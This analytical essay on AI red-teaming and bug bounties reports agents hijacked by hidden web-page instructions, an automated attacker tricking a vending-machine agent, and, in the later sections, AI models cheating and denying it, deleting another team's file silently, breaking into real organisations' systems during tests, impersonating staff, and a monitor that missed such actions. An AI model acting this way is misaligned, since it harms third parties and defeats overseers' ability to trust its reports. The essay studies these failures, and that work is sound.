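In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), who runs operations at HackerOne, dates the change to February and describes January as the last month when people submitted reports themselves. More advanced AI models and tools then came out, and the number of reports across the industry at least doubled. HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter than in any earlier quarter, and 130 percent more than a year before.

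A report now takes almost no effort to write, but somebody still has to check it. *Agents vs. agents*, from the search software company Elastic, estimates that a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes to check. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At 45 minutes each, checking them would occupy one engineer full time for all six months, mostly with reports that lead nowhere.

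Many of the new reports are good, though. HackerOne counted 76 percent more submissions in March 2026 than a year earlier, and the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about a quarter. If those figures are right, confirmed findings rose as fast as total submissions, but there were still about three unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one. Splunk, a security software company, cautions that such figures don't prove AI caused every increase.

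### Testing by invitation

There is about an 80 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, most outsiders paid to test leading AI models will be people the developers have invited, vetted or paid before.

Companies rely on bug hunters' track records mostly to save time. A company can look up a hunter's record in seconds but may need an hour to check a report. If it can't read every report, the easiest solution is to read those from people who have been right before.

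GitHub, where programmers store and share code, made this choice openly. On 27 July 2026 it split its bounty into a public programme and a permanent, invitation-only VIP programme. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level. A hunter can qualify for the VIP programme with one critical finding or a larger number of lesser ones. The table uses the rates GitHub (2026) published and adds what the qualifying findings would earn in each programme.

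| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify | Public pay for those findings | VIP pay for the same findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $1,750 | $7,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The public programme is now a trial that pays a third of the full rate or less. People who pass it get the full rate, faster answers and closer contact with GitHub's engineers.

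Apple confirmed to the Financial Times that it now limits how many bug reports one person can submit, and said that people still have to check each one, according to *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (Chris, 2026). *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes the cap as a limit on open reports, so a productive hunter has to wait for Apple to deal with earlier reports before submitting more. Researchers at a company called Bynario complained that the cap held up their reports of dozens of flaws, including a macOS exploit that TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) values at $200,000.

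Google went furthest. In March 2026 it complained about reports of attacks that an AI had made up, and about others that described real bugs that didn't affect security. It first required more proof in reports on its most important open-source projects and stopped paying for product flaws in the less important ones. On 1 October it stopped accepting new reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty until early 2027, according to HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026).

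Security history supports part of this forecast. Companies gave their best hunters private programmes long before AI wrote any reports, and an older post, GitHub's *How one bug bounty researcher chooses the features they investigate*, mentions a VIP programme. But those programmes supplemented public ones that paid properly. Cutting the public rewards, or closing the public programmes entirely, is a response to the new volume of reports.

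Another reason for AI developers to choose their testers is that some findings are dangerous. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it opened in March, but periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. Researchers have to apply to join these campaigns. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its staff in testing its defences. The biological campaigns will probably stay closed even if reports become fewer or are filtered better, because the findings would still need to be kept secret.

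Inviting testers can produce a more varied group than an open bounty, which attracts people who already hunt bounties, most of them men with similar training. In July Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. A company that picks its testers can look for a linguist in Nairobi, but it can also pick people who won't embarrass it.

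Bounty rules won't stop anybody with an account from attacking a chatbot and posting the result. But outsiders risk losing pay, access to unprotected models and a reasonable chance that somebody at the company reads their report. The forecast will be wrong if, at the end of 2028, most leading developers pay newcomers on the same terms as their chosen testers. An early sign will come in 2027, when Google is due to reopen its bounty. If it does so without new entry requirements, and GitHub restores its public rewards, the restrictions of 2026 will look like the result of a temporary panic.

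### Machines take over the routine attacks

Software already does much of the repetitive work of attacking models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI system that the company trained to attack its own models and uses only internally. During training, GPT-Red faced a group of defending models. It earned a reward for each failure it caused, such as getting an agent to obey instructions an outsider had hidden in a web page. A defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and still finishing its task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

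OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers at attacking GPT-5.1, an older model, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red broke the model in 84 percent of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13 percent. The comparison counts scenarios that somebody managed to break, so GPT-Red benefits from being able to keep trying without getting tired, but it would have that advantage in real work too. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to slash a price and cancel another customer's order.

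Automated attackers can now do more than repeat old tricks, which may worry human testers. OpenAI said earlier systems tended to reuse known strategies or invent new ones that didn't work. But an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI then used the finding in training, and attacks of this kind now work less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

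Only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but the model was trained against GPT-Red, and an attacker using different methods could do much better. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers.

People also had to specify, for each training scenario, what GPT-Red could control and what counted as a successful attack. An automated attacker of this kind can find many ways to make an agent leak a file, but it won't detect that the agent makes lonely users lonelier unless somebody has thought of that harm and found a way to score it.

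Security offers a recent precedent, in which an AI penetration tester from the company XBOW reported 285 flaws and became the first non-human to top HackerOne's American leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits a checking step that doesn't use a language model, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. He advises against believing a language model that reports a flaw. PentesterLab (2026), a training company, drew a similar lesson from bug hunters' accounts of building such agents. Most of their effort went into what surrounds the model, including choosing targets and checking results. PentesterLab also describes a trial in which one autonomous agent searched for almost twelve hours and missed a flaw that nobody had yet published.

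Checking reports is becoming automatic as well. HackerOne's agents now process close to half of all reports and close clear-cut cases, such as spam and duplicates. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these easier decisions, and a person reviews the decision if the hunter objects.

Elastic's system handles harder cases. One AI agent assesses whether a realistic attacker would gain anything from the reported flaw, and a second agent makes its own assessment before seeing the first one's. If the claim looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary computer that shuts down after half an hour. These steps cost about $2 a report, and an engineer makes the final decision.

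On 764 old reports, the system's decisions matched those of Elastic's engineers 85 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the system rejects about 70 percent of reports. If the engineers rejected a similar share, a program that rejected everything would match them 70 percent of the time. At the end of the system's tuning on a sample of 300 reports, the engineers had not accepted roughly a third of the reports it marked for acceptance.

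Elastic adjusted its report filter to fit more than 3,300 past decisions, and the filter requires stronger evidence for kinds of flaw that engineers have rarely accepted. This is sensible for familiar mistakes, but an unfamiliar flaw that resembles one of those kinds is less likely to be judged fairly. A similar filter for reports about AI models could do more damage, because people disagree much more about which of a model's answers are harmful, and the filter would be fitted to one company's judgments.

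By the end of 2028, AI systems will very likely (about 90 percent) write nearly all the attacks that large developers run on their models before release. People will probably still choose most of the harms to test and settle the disputed results, but this is less certain (perhaps 70 percent). Security history supports the general pattern, since scanners and fuzzers took over simple checks and left the rest to people. It is a weaker guide now that AI also does some of the judging. The forecast would be less credible if human teams regularly beat AI attackers on routine scenarios against new models, or if developers let AI systems decide what counts as harm and seldom overruled them.

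### Cheap tests and a small elite

If a company can run a standard set of attacks for a few dollars, people who charge for a week of the same work will lose their customers. Some will start selling the automated test with a certificate, and a few will work on problems for which no standard test exists. By the end of 2028, AI testing will probably (with only about 55 percent confidence) have split into cheap compliance testing, which companies buy mainly to satisfy a regulator or a customer, and a small group of well-paid researchers.

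Demand for cheap tests exists. Faily and colleagues warned that some clients buy a penetration test for the certificate, and Ren and colleagues found that some Chinese companies tested only what a regulator might punish. Neither kind of buyer has much reason to pay testers to follow their curiosity. Cheap tests are also becoming available. HackerOne previewed an automated penetration-testing service in October 2025, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as a way to prove continuously, and at large scale, that flaws are exploitable.

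GitHub's VIP rewards and OpenAI's private campaigns concentrate money and access on people with a track record. A developer has good reason to pay a lot for someone who can design a good test for a model that may recognise when it is being tested, because very few people have done it.

The forecast is doubtful because something similar should already have happened to penetration testing, and it didn't. Clients have been able to buy automatic scanners for decades, yet they still hire people like Happe and Cito's interviewees. Even routine testing depends partly on knowing things about the client that a scanner can't detect, such as why a forgotten server is still running. AI products also differ from client to client. A bank that connects a chatbot to its customers' accounts may want a competent person to spend a week testing it, without needing one of the world's best.

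An AI agent can now also read the bank's documents and ask its staff questions, so the work that kept people in the middle of the market is at risk too, though clients may not trust the agent's answers. This forecast will be wrong if ordinary companies are still buying more human-led tests of their AI products each year in 2028. Regulators could also prevent the split by requiring testers to choose some of their own targets, which would make the cheapest certificate harder to sell.

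### Beginners lose the easy finds

A beginner's first valid report usually concerns a simple flaw, and AI agents are now looking for the same flaws. The hunter described earlier could expect $25 an hour from quick searches in a new programme, with an 80 percent chance of being the first to report any flaw found. If agents report a flaw first nine times out of ten, the expected pay drops to about $3 an hour, the same as in an old programme that others had already searched. Lee reports more duplicates where several people run AI scanners on the same open-source code.

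GitHub's new rules add to the problem. In May 2026 it began requiring a working exploit with every report, and sending branded merchandise instead of money to people whose findings led to a fix but posed no significant risk. Newcomers to its public programme can also submit at most four reports until they have a good enough record to lift the limit.

If each report had about a 25 percent chance of turning out to be exploitable, HackerOne's average, 32 percent of newcomers would use up all four reports without a success. Beginners probably do worse than average, and if their chance were 10 percent, 66 percent of them would have no success. GitHub says that four reports are enough for someone with a genuine finding to prove it. That is true if they already know which findings are genuine, but people used to learn this by having reports rejected.

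Some projects no longer accept reports through HackerOne from researchers without a record. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that its volunteers had received more than 30 reports in a month around the new year, more than they could handle. Since 19 February, researchers without a record have had to contact the project's security team through a chat group instead.

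Hackers also lost easy finds when web frameworks began to block injection attacks. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* shows that another common web flaw has declined since 2024, while faulty access controls have become more common. HackerOne thinks this suggests that understanding a system now matters more. It may be right, but finding the simplest access flaws takes little more than changing a number in a web address, which an AI agent can do continuously.

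When a framework removes a flaw, nobody can find it. This time the easy flaws still exist, but AI agents find them before beginners do. Moving to a new kind of product would not help beginners for long, because the agents can test those products too.

People who attack AI models face a similar difficulty. In 2024 they could break some models in minutes. Now developers train models against automated attackers before release, and OpenAI's public safety bounty doesn't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. Students can still learn well by practising on older open models, but breaking a model that everyone knows is weak is unlikely to impress an employer.

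There is about a 75 percent chance that beginners will find it clearly harder to get a first paid finding in 2028 than in 2025. HackerOne could use its own records to test this forecast by publishing the share of new hunters who get a valid report accepted within a year of joining. If that share has not fallen, the forecast is wrong. Companies could also prevent the decline by reserving some targets for beginners and barring automated tools from those targets. Contest organisers already make similar efforts, and bounty programmes that depend on experienced hunters have a reason to help beginners gain experience.

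### Rules for flaws that resemble bugs

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it asked people to report problems with a model's behaviour somewhere else, because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Three years later OpenAI opened a separate bounty for AI safety, but its rules suggest the company has changed its mind only about safety problems that resemble bugs.

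OpenAI's new programme accepts reports that an outsider's text can hijack a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also consider other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and can be fixed with specific steps. A repeatable failure with a specific fix is easy to handle because an engineer can confirm it in a few tries, repair it, and check the repair.

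They also leave a lot out. A flaw that lets a web page hijack one in five visiting agents doesn't qualify, even though the page would hijack about 200 agents if 1,000 visited. A model that gives somewhat worse advice to some of its users probably wouldn't qualify either, because nobody could list discrete steps to fix it.

Security work also offers larger rewards. The journalist Quinn reports a maximum of $7,500 for findings in OpenAI's safety programme, at a time when its security programme offered up to $100,000. The gap partly reflects how much damage a break into OpenAI's systems could do, but it also gives hunters a financial reason to spend their time on security.

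Coordinated disclosure works best for repairs that somebody can finish and check, so the companies will probably agree first on deadlines and proof for hijacked agents and stolen data, and only later, if at all, for failures that show up as a difference in averages. This forecast is about 85 percent likely, which makes it the second most likely of the five, after the automation of routine attacks. People can send both kinds of report through FLARE-AI, but it can't make a developer agree on what counts as a repair.

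Companies disagree about even the easier rules. GitHub tells bug hunters that users who choose to give an AI tool untrusted content are responsible if hidden instructions in that content take effect. OpenAI pays for some reports of agents hijacked by outside text. Each position makes sense, since GitHub can't vouch for more than 600 million collections of code, and OpenAI sells agents that are meant to read strangers' web pages. But a tester who finds a hidden instruction that works on both companies' products may find that only one of them considers it a flaw.

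This forecast rests mostly on old habits. AI systems that hunt for flaws strengthen it because they can produce thousands of reports about doubtful answers, which gives companies even more reason to insist on failures that another machine can reproduce. The forecast would be wrong if several large developers agreed on a common deadline and a common test for whether a fix worked for rare or statistical failures before doing so for hijacked agents.

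### The case for wider participation

Cheap AI tools could bring more people into testing, and some evidence suggests they already have. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, reports in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that it received 453 percent more submissions than before the increase began in October 2025. The share of reports whose finders said they had used AI rose from 16 percent to about 66 percent. Wordfence pays the same whether or not finders use AI, so they had no financial reason to lie. The company responded to the increase by expanding its checking.

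More reports don't necessarily mean more hunters, since one hunter with an agent can send as many reports as ten hunters without one. But HackerOne's steady rate of exploitable findings counts against the idea that AI has brought in only spam. Lee also says that HackerOne uses its data to identify promising newcomers and help them join more programmes. If automatic checking becomes cheap and reliable enough, companies will have less need to keep strangers out. That is the best reason not to put the forecast about invitations above 80 percent.

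Rewards for serious flaws are rising as well. HackerOne (2025) reported that its bounty programmes had paid out $81 million, 13 percent more than the year before. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger increase by OpenAI in November 2026, when the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The company also promised to make up the difference for hunters it had paid at the old rates in the previous 30 days.

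This is good news for hunters, but it helps newcomers less than the $172,000 maximum suggests. The highest basic reward has stayed at $100,000 since the increase covered in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The rest comes from bonuses for well-made reports and from a five-level loyalty scheme that pays more at higher levels. A talented newcomer can still earn a great deal for one brilliant finding, but a regular earns more for the same work, so OpenAI has combined higher pay with the same preference for known testers that GitHub showed in July.

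Companies may have more bugs to pay for than they can handle. HackerOne (2026) found that security teams now fix critical flaws 61 percent faster than two years earlier, but the backlog of valid, unrepaired findings has grown by 131 percent. A company in that position gains little from more hunters, however cheap their tools. In McKinsey's interview *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague therefore emphasizes faster checking and repair.

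AI tools could make a bigger difference to people who have never hunted bounties. A doctor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice to patients with poor English could now have an agent ask the chatbot 500 versions of the same questions overnight and sort the answers. She would only have to grade the answers where medical knowledge matters, but she would still have trouble finding a bounty programme that accepted the result.

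## Failures that exploit hunting tends to miss

The doctor's result would be hard to report partly because she got it without breaking into anything. Computer security has overlooked this kind of harm before, and its history suggests where AI testers may overlook it too.

### When the attacker has the password

In their history of the 1990s underground, Goerzen and Coleman write that harassment, surveillance and the targeting of activists got substantial attention only later, and from other communities. Adam Shostack, who otherwise admired the history, disagreed on his blog. He pointed out that the cypherpunks, many of whom were hackers, already worried about surveillance and the targeting of activists in the mid-1990s. They promoted encryption as a defence against governments and campaigned against export controls on cryptography. Programmers of the time also wrote privacy software such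 as Mixmaster, which hid who sent an email.

Shostack, who called his objection "a bit of a nit", is right about surveillance but doesn't mention harassment, which is a different problem. The cypherpunks wanted to stop outsiders from reading people's messages. Encryption does that well, but it doesn't protect a woman whose husband knows her password.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) examines how people use technology to abuse their partners. Working with New York City's office on domestic violence, the researchers held focus groups with 39 survivors, all women, and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They counted 27 types of attack, many of which needed very little skill. One woman's husband had bought her a phone in his own name, and the phone company refused to transfer it to her. Other abusers read the call records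 on a shared family plan, forced their partners to reveal passwords, or followed them with an app meant for finding friends.

Freed and colleagues call such a person a "UI-bound adversary", someone who is properly logged in and does harm through the ordinary buttons and menus. A penetration tester who examined the family plan would probably find nothing wrong with it, because the husband, as the account holder, is allowed to see the bill and needs no exploit to do so.

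Slupska (2019), in *Safe at Home*, reviewed forty papers on smart home security and found almost no mention of partner abuse. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, tried to fill this gap with threat modelling, a security method for working out who might attack a system, and how, before anyone does. They applied it to an internet-connected door lock, but asked about risks to people instead of risks to the lock. Features that let the owner check who came home and when, or cancel someone's access from a phone, are useful against burglars, but they also let an abusive husband who owns the lock track his wife and lock her out.

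The gap remains. *Threat Me Right* (2025) finds that the standard threat-modelling tools cover technical threats thoroughly but are often unsuited to cases where an abuser uses technology as its makers intended. Hutchings, a computer scientist at Cambridge, writes that computer security protects systems from unauthorised users, but in partner abuse the threat is often the administrator.

These harms aren't rare. *SoK*, a review of online abuse by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, draws on a three-year survey of 50,000 people in 22 countries. Forty-eight percent reported some form of online hate or harassment, 7 percent reported stalking, and 6 percent said somebody they knew had taken over one of their accounts. Thomas and colleagues found that existing protections focus almost entirely on crime for profit. They give a reason unrelated to culture, which is that defenders can discourage fraud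 by cutting off the money but have no similar way to deter people who act out of hatred or a wish for control.

That explains why the problem remains unsolved, but not why forty papers on smart homes barely mentioned it, since adding an abusive partner to a list of possible attackers takes almost no effort. Most of those papers presumably came from academics, not bounty hunters, so the security field as a whole seems to overlook the problem.

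### What AI companies count as a flaw

AI companies' rules for reporting flaws show a similar preference. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 percent had no disclosure policy or other public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 percent mentioned AI problems. Among companies that build the underlying models, about half mentioned AI problems and only 8 percent had no channel.

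The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the problems they named. Model extraction means copying a model by querying it, and prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model reads.

| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Breaches of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
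| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept a problem that looks like a break-in. When they exclude a problem, they usually give reasons an exploit hunter would recognise. Eight companies said the problem had no demonstrable impact, five said nobody could reproduce it reliably, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. A phone company could give that last reason in the case of the husband and the bill.

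Companies generally pay at least as much for the AI flaws they accept as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for both, nine usually paid more for AI flaws and four paid less.

Some companies have also been slow to say which reports they accept. Academics published the first attack for extracting a model in 2016, but no company declared such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. A company may still accept a report of a flaw that its policy doesn't list. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs, although its policy didn't mention AI.

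To compare these policies with the harm AI does, Piao and colleagues took 320 incidents involving companies in their sample from a public database. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent of the incidents, and misinformation 15 percent, but only about 5 percent of the companies accept reports of such problems. Academic security researchers also focus on other problems. More than half of the AI papers that Piao and colleagues took from four security conferences dealt with fooling a model with altered inputs, tampering with its training data or extracting it.

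Fewer than half of the public incidents counted by Piao and colleagues concern the safety of what models produce, although the paper says most do. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation add up to 41 percent, or 47 percent by another count in the paper. Attacks, unreliable models and breaches of privacy account for about 40 percent, and companies' policies cover many problems of those kinds, so the mismatch between policies and incidents is large but not total.

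Piao and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the comparison. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably contains too many false stories that spread widely and too few break-ins that a company quietly repaired. Papers from security conferences naturally deal with security. And a company that won't pay strangers to report a problem may still test for it. Piao and colleagues didn't examine red teams, so their study is better evidence of what outside hunters have a reason to look for than of what companies miss. They recommend that companies track harmful content through separate reporting channels and by monitoring how people use their products, and they don't argue that bounties should cover it.

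### A flatterer with no enemy

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

The model flattered users without anyone having attacked it. OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked like an improvement combined to cause this. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer to hear that they're right, and this reward weakened the main reward, which had kept the flattery in check.

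OpenAI had tested the update before release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though the company also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

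Exploit hunters learn to imagine a malicious user, which helps little when the user is the victim and may be enjoying the conversation. This is probably the clearest case of an AI company missing a failure because its safety tests assumed an attacker.

But security habits were only partly to blame. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, though they couldn't point to a definite fault. The automated tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it, and later called this the wrong decision. A hacker might also have dismissed the testers' unease because they had no working demonstration. However, the evidence that outweighed it came from product testing, where success means pleasing customers.

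OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the trial results looked good and the only evidence of the problems was testers' judgement.

### Harm in small amounts

At the time of the update, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With so many users, a change that nobody would notice in one conversation can hurt a lot of people.

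Suppose a model has 500 million weekly users, and one in a hundred asks it a question about a personal crisis each week. If an update raised the share of bad answers to these questions from 2 percent to 3 percent, about 50,000 more people a week would get a bad answer. A tester who read 100 answers from each version would expect to find two bad ones from the old version and three from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the tester would have to grade about 3,800 answers from each version.

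Even then, the tester could not offer any single answer as proof, because the old version gave bad answers too and might have given that one. Discrimination is often hard to detect for a similar reason, since a refusal to one applicant may look reasonable until somebody compares it with the answers that similar applicants received.

Harm can also build up across one person's conversations. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely user every evening for a month may never write a reply that a judge would mark as harmful. Most of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested one message and one reply at a time, so they would miss this kind of harm.

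Security researchers have had the same difficulty with harassment. Thomas and colleagues describe campaigns in which many people vote down one person's videos. Each vote is an ordinary use of the website, and the harm comes from the number of votes.

Such harm is hard to find statistically, but that isn't the only obstacle. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update by comparing two versions on real users, which is a sensible way to look for a small change. But the company looked mainly at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which don't show whether people made worse decisions afterwards.

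Bounties can include this kind of work. Piao and colleagues mention that Skyscanner, a travel company, gives hunters a sample query for testing its AI for bias. But bounty payments still favour quicker discoveries.

### Cheating on an ordinary job

An AI agent can do harm while working on a legitimate task. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

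People who trained in capture-the-flag contests may be slow to see this as a fault. Players in those contests prove they have succeeded by producing the flag, and other players admire unexpected ways of getting it. A tester who records only whether a model found the flag could easily mistake cheating for skill. AISI evidently also looked at how the models got their results.

Gray Swan, which runs the Arena contests, has also begun to measure cheating. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using,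 and finished without telling anyone.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that other benchmarks on the tracker cover ideological bias and "dark patterns" (ways of manipulating users).

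Gray Swan's tracker is good evidence against the idea that red-teamers notice only what an attacker can do. If habits from contests strongly shaped the field, Gray Swan would be an unlikely company to publish one.

Some of the old emphasis may remain. Gray Swan lists results for 54 models on its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 on its cheating test. This difference doesn't prove that the company cares less about cheating, since it may find chatbots easier to test than agents, or may have started the cheating test later. A more important limit, which GPT-Red shares, is that somebody has to think of each scenario beforehand and decide how to score it.

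Interest in cheating also grew after a break-in. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. InternetUA reports that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This cheating took the form of an exploit, which anybody in security could recognise.

### When the test is the fault

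OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the internet was available. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, and in four runs it attacked the real one instead. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data.

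Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used passwords stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that it was real and stopped.

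The earliest of these attacks took place in April, and nobody noticed them until late July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed either. In August Anthropic found a fourth attack, from January, among records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

Testers of dangerous capabilities naturally concentrate on what the model can do and may forget to check the equipment around it. Habits borrowed from security don't fully explain this failure, because the instructions for these exercises, unlike a penetration tester's contract, set no scope. Anthropic thinks that setting one would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

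The faulty setup also made it harder to recognise a fault in the models. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the attack and changed the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it largely carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

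The same reasoning could mislead the software Anthropic uses to check its models' work. One monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the attack. When researchers hid the model's written reasoning and left only its instructions and actions visible, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic ran separate alignment tests before releasing its models, which is further evidence that AI companies look for problems other than attacks. Those tests had not revealed anything this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed clues about whether the surroundings were real and offered no permitted way to succeed. It has since added one.

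Internet access was deliberate in AISI's July incident, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, so better checks on connections wouldn't have prevented it. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents powered by OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online in British tests. Such incidents happen outside hacking exercises too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff while an outside company was running an alignment evaluation. The agents didn't reach any private data.

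### Found, but not fixed

Some failures persist even after testers find them. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness before the intrusions, and had published examples. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched for users' passwords.

Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included a possible remedy. That version practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it earned a reward only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get round the obstacle. The other version skipped these exercises and learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic released this second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal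 variation between training runs.

Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 less well aligned. When it made the decision, though, the warning was weak, and the company had some evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. A more imaginative red team wouldn't have solved this problem, because Anthropic had to decide how much usefulness to give up for an uncertain gain in safety.

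Exploit hunters' habits matter more when nobody takes responsibility for a finding. Hackers win respect for finding a flaw first, not for checking six months later that the repair still works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organisations track all issues, rank them by risk, repair them and confirm that the repairs haven't caused new problems. Otherwise, it warns, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

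Some companies make it hard to tell whether anyone has taken responsibility for AI problems. Piao and colleagues found eight, including OpenAI, GitHub and Dropbox, that sent people reporting these problems to a separate form or address and offered no reward. They suggest that future research should identify which department receives the reports. If software engineers handle ordinary bugs and data scientists handle AI problems, the data scientists may have no routine for fixing them, which could mean retraining a model.

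Piao and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies about an attack on their language-processing models. The researchers got little response, and most of the model suppliers did not fix the problem at the time. Poller and colleagues found that ordinary software companies also have trouble turning findings into lasting habits.

### Is culture really the cause?

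Jailbreaks are a good reason for caution about blaming culture for every missed failure. Hunters love them, and a successful one is easy to demonstrate, yet most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. That is a company's judgement about damage and repair, and it has little to do with hunters' tastes.

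Contracts can limit even testers who know what they want to examine. In October 2026, the independent evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the company's August report. The reviewers explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could remove any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but they had no way to look for problems that the report had left out.

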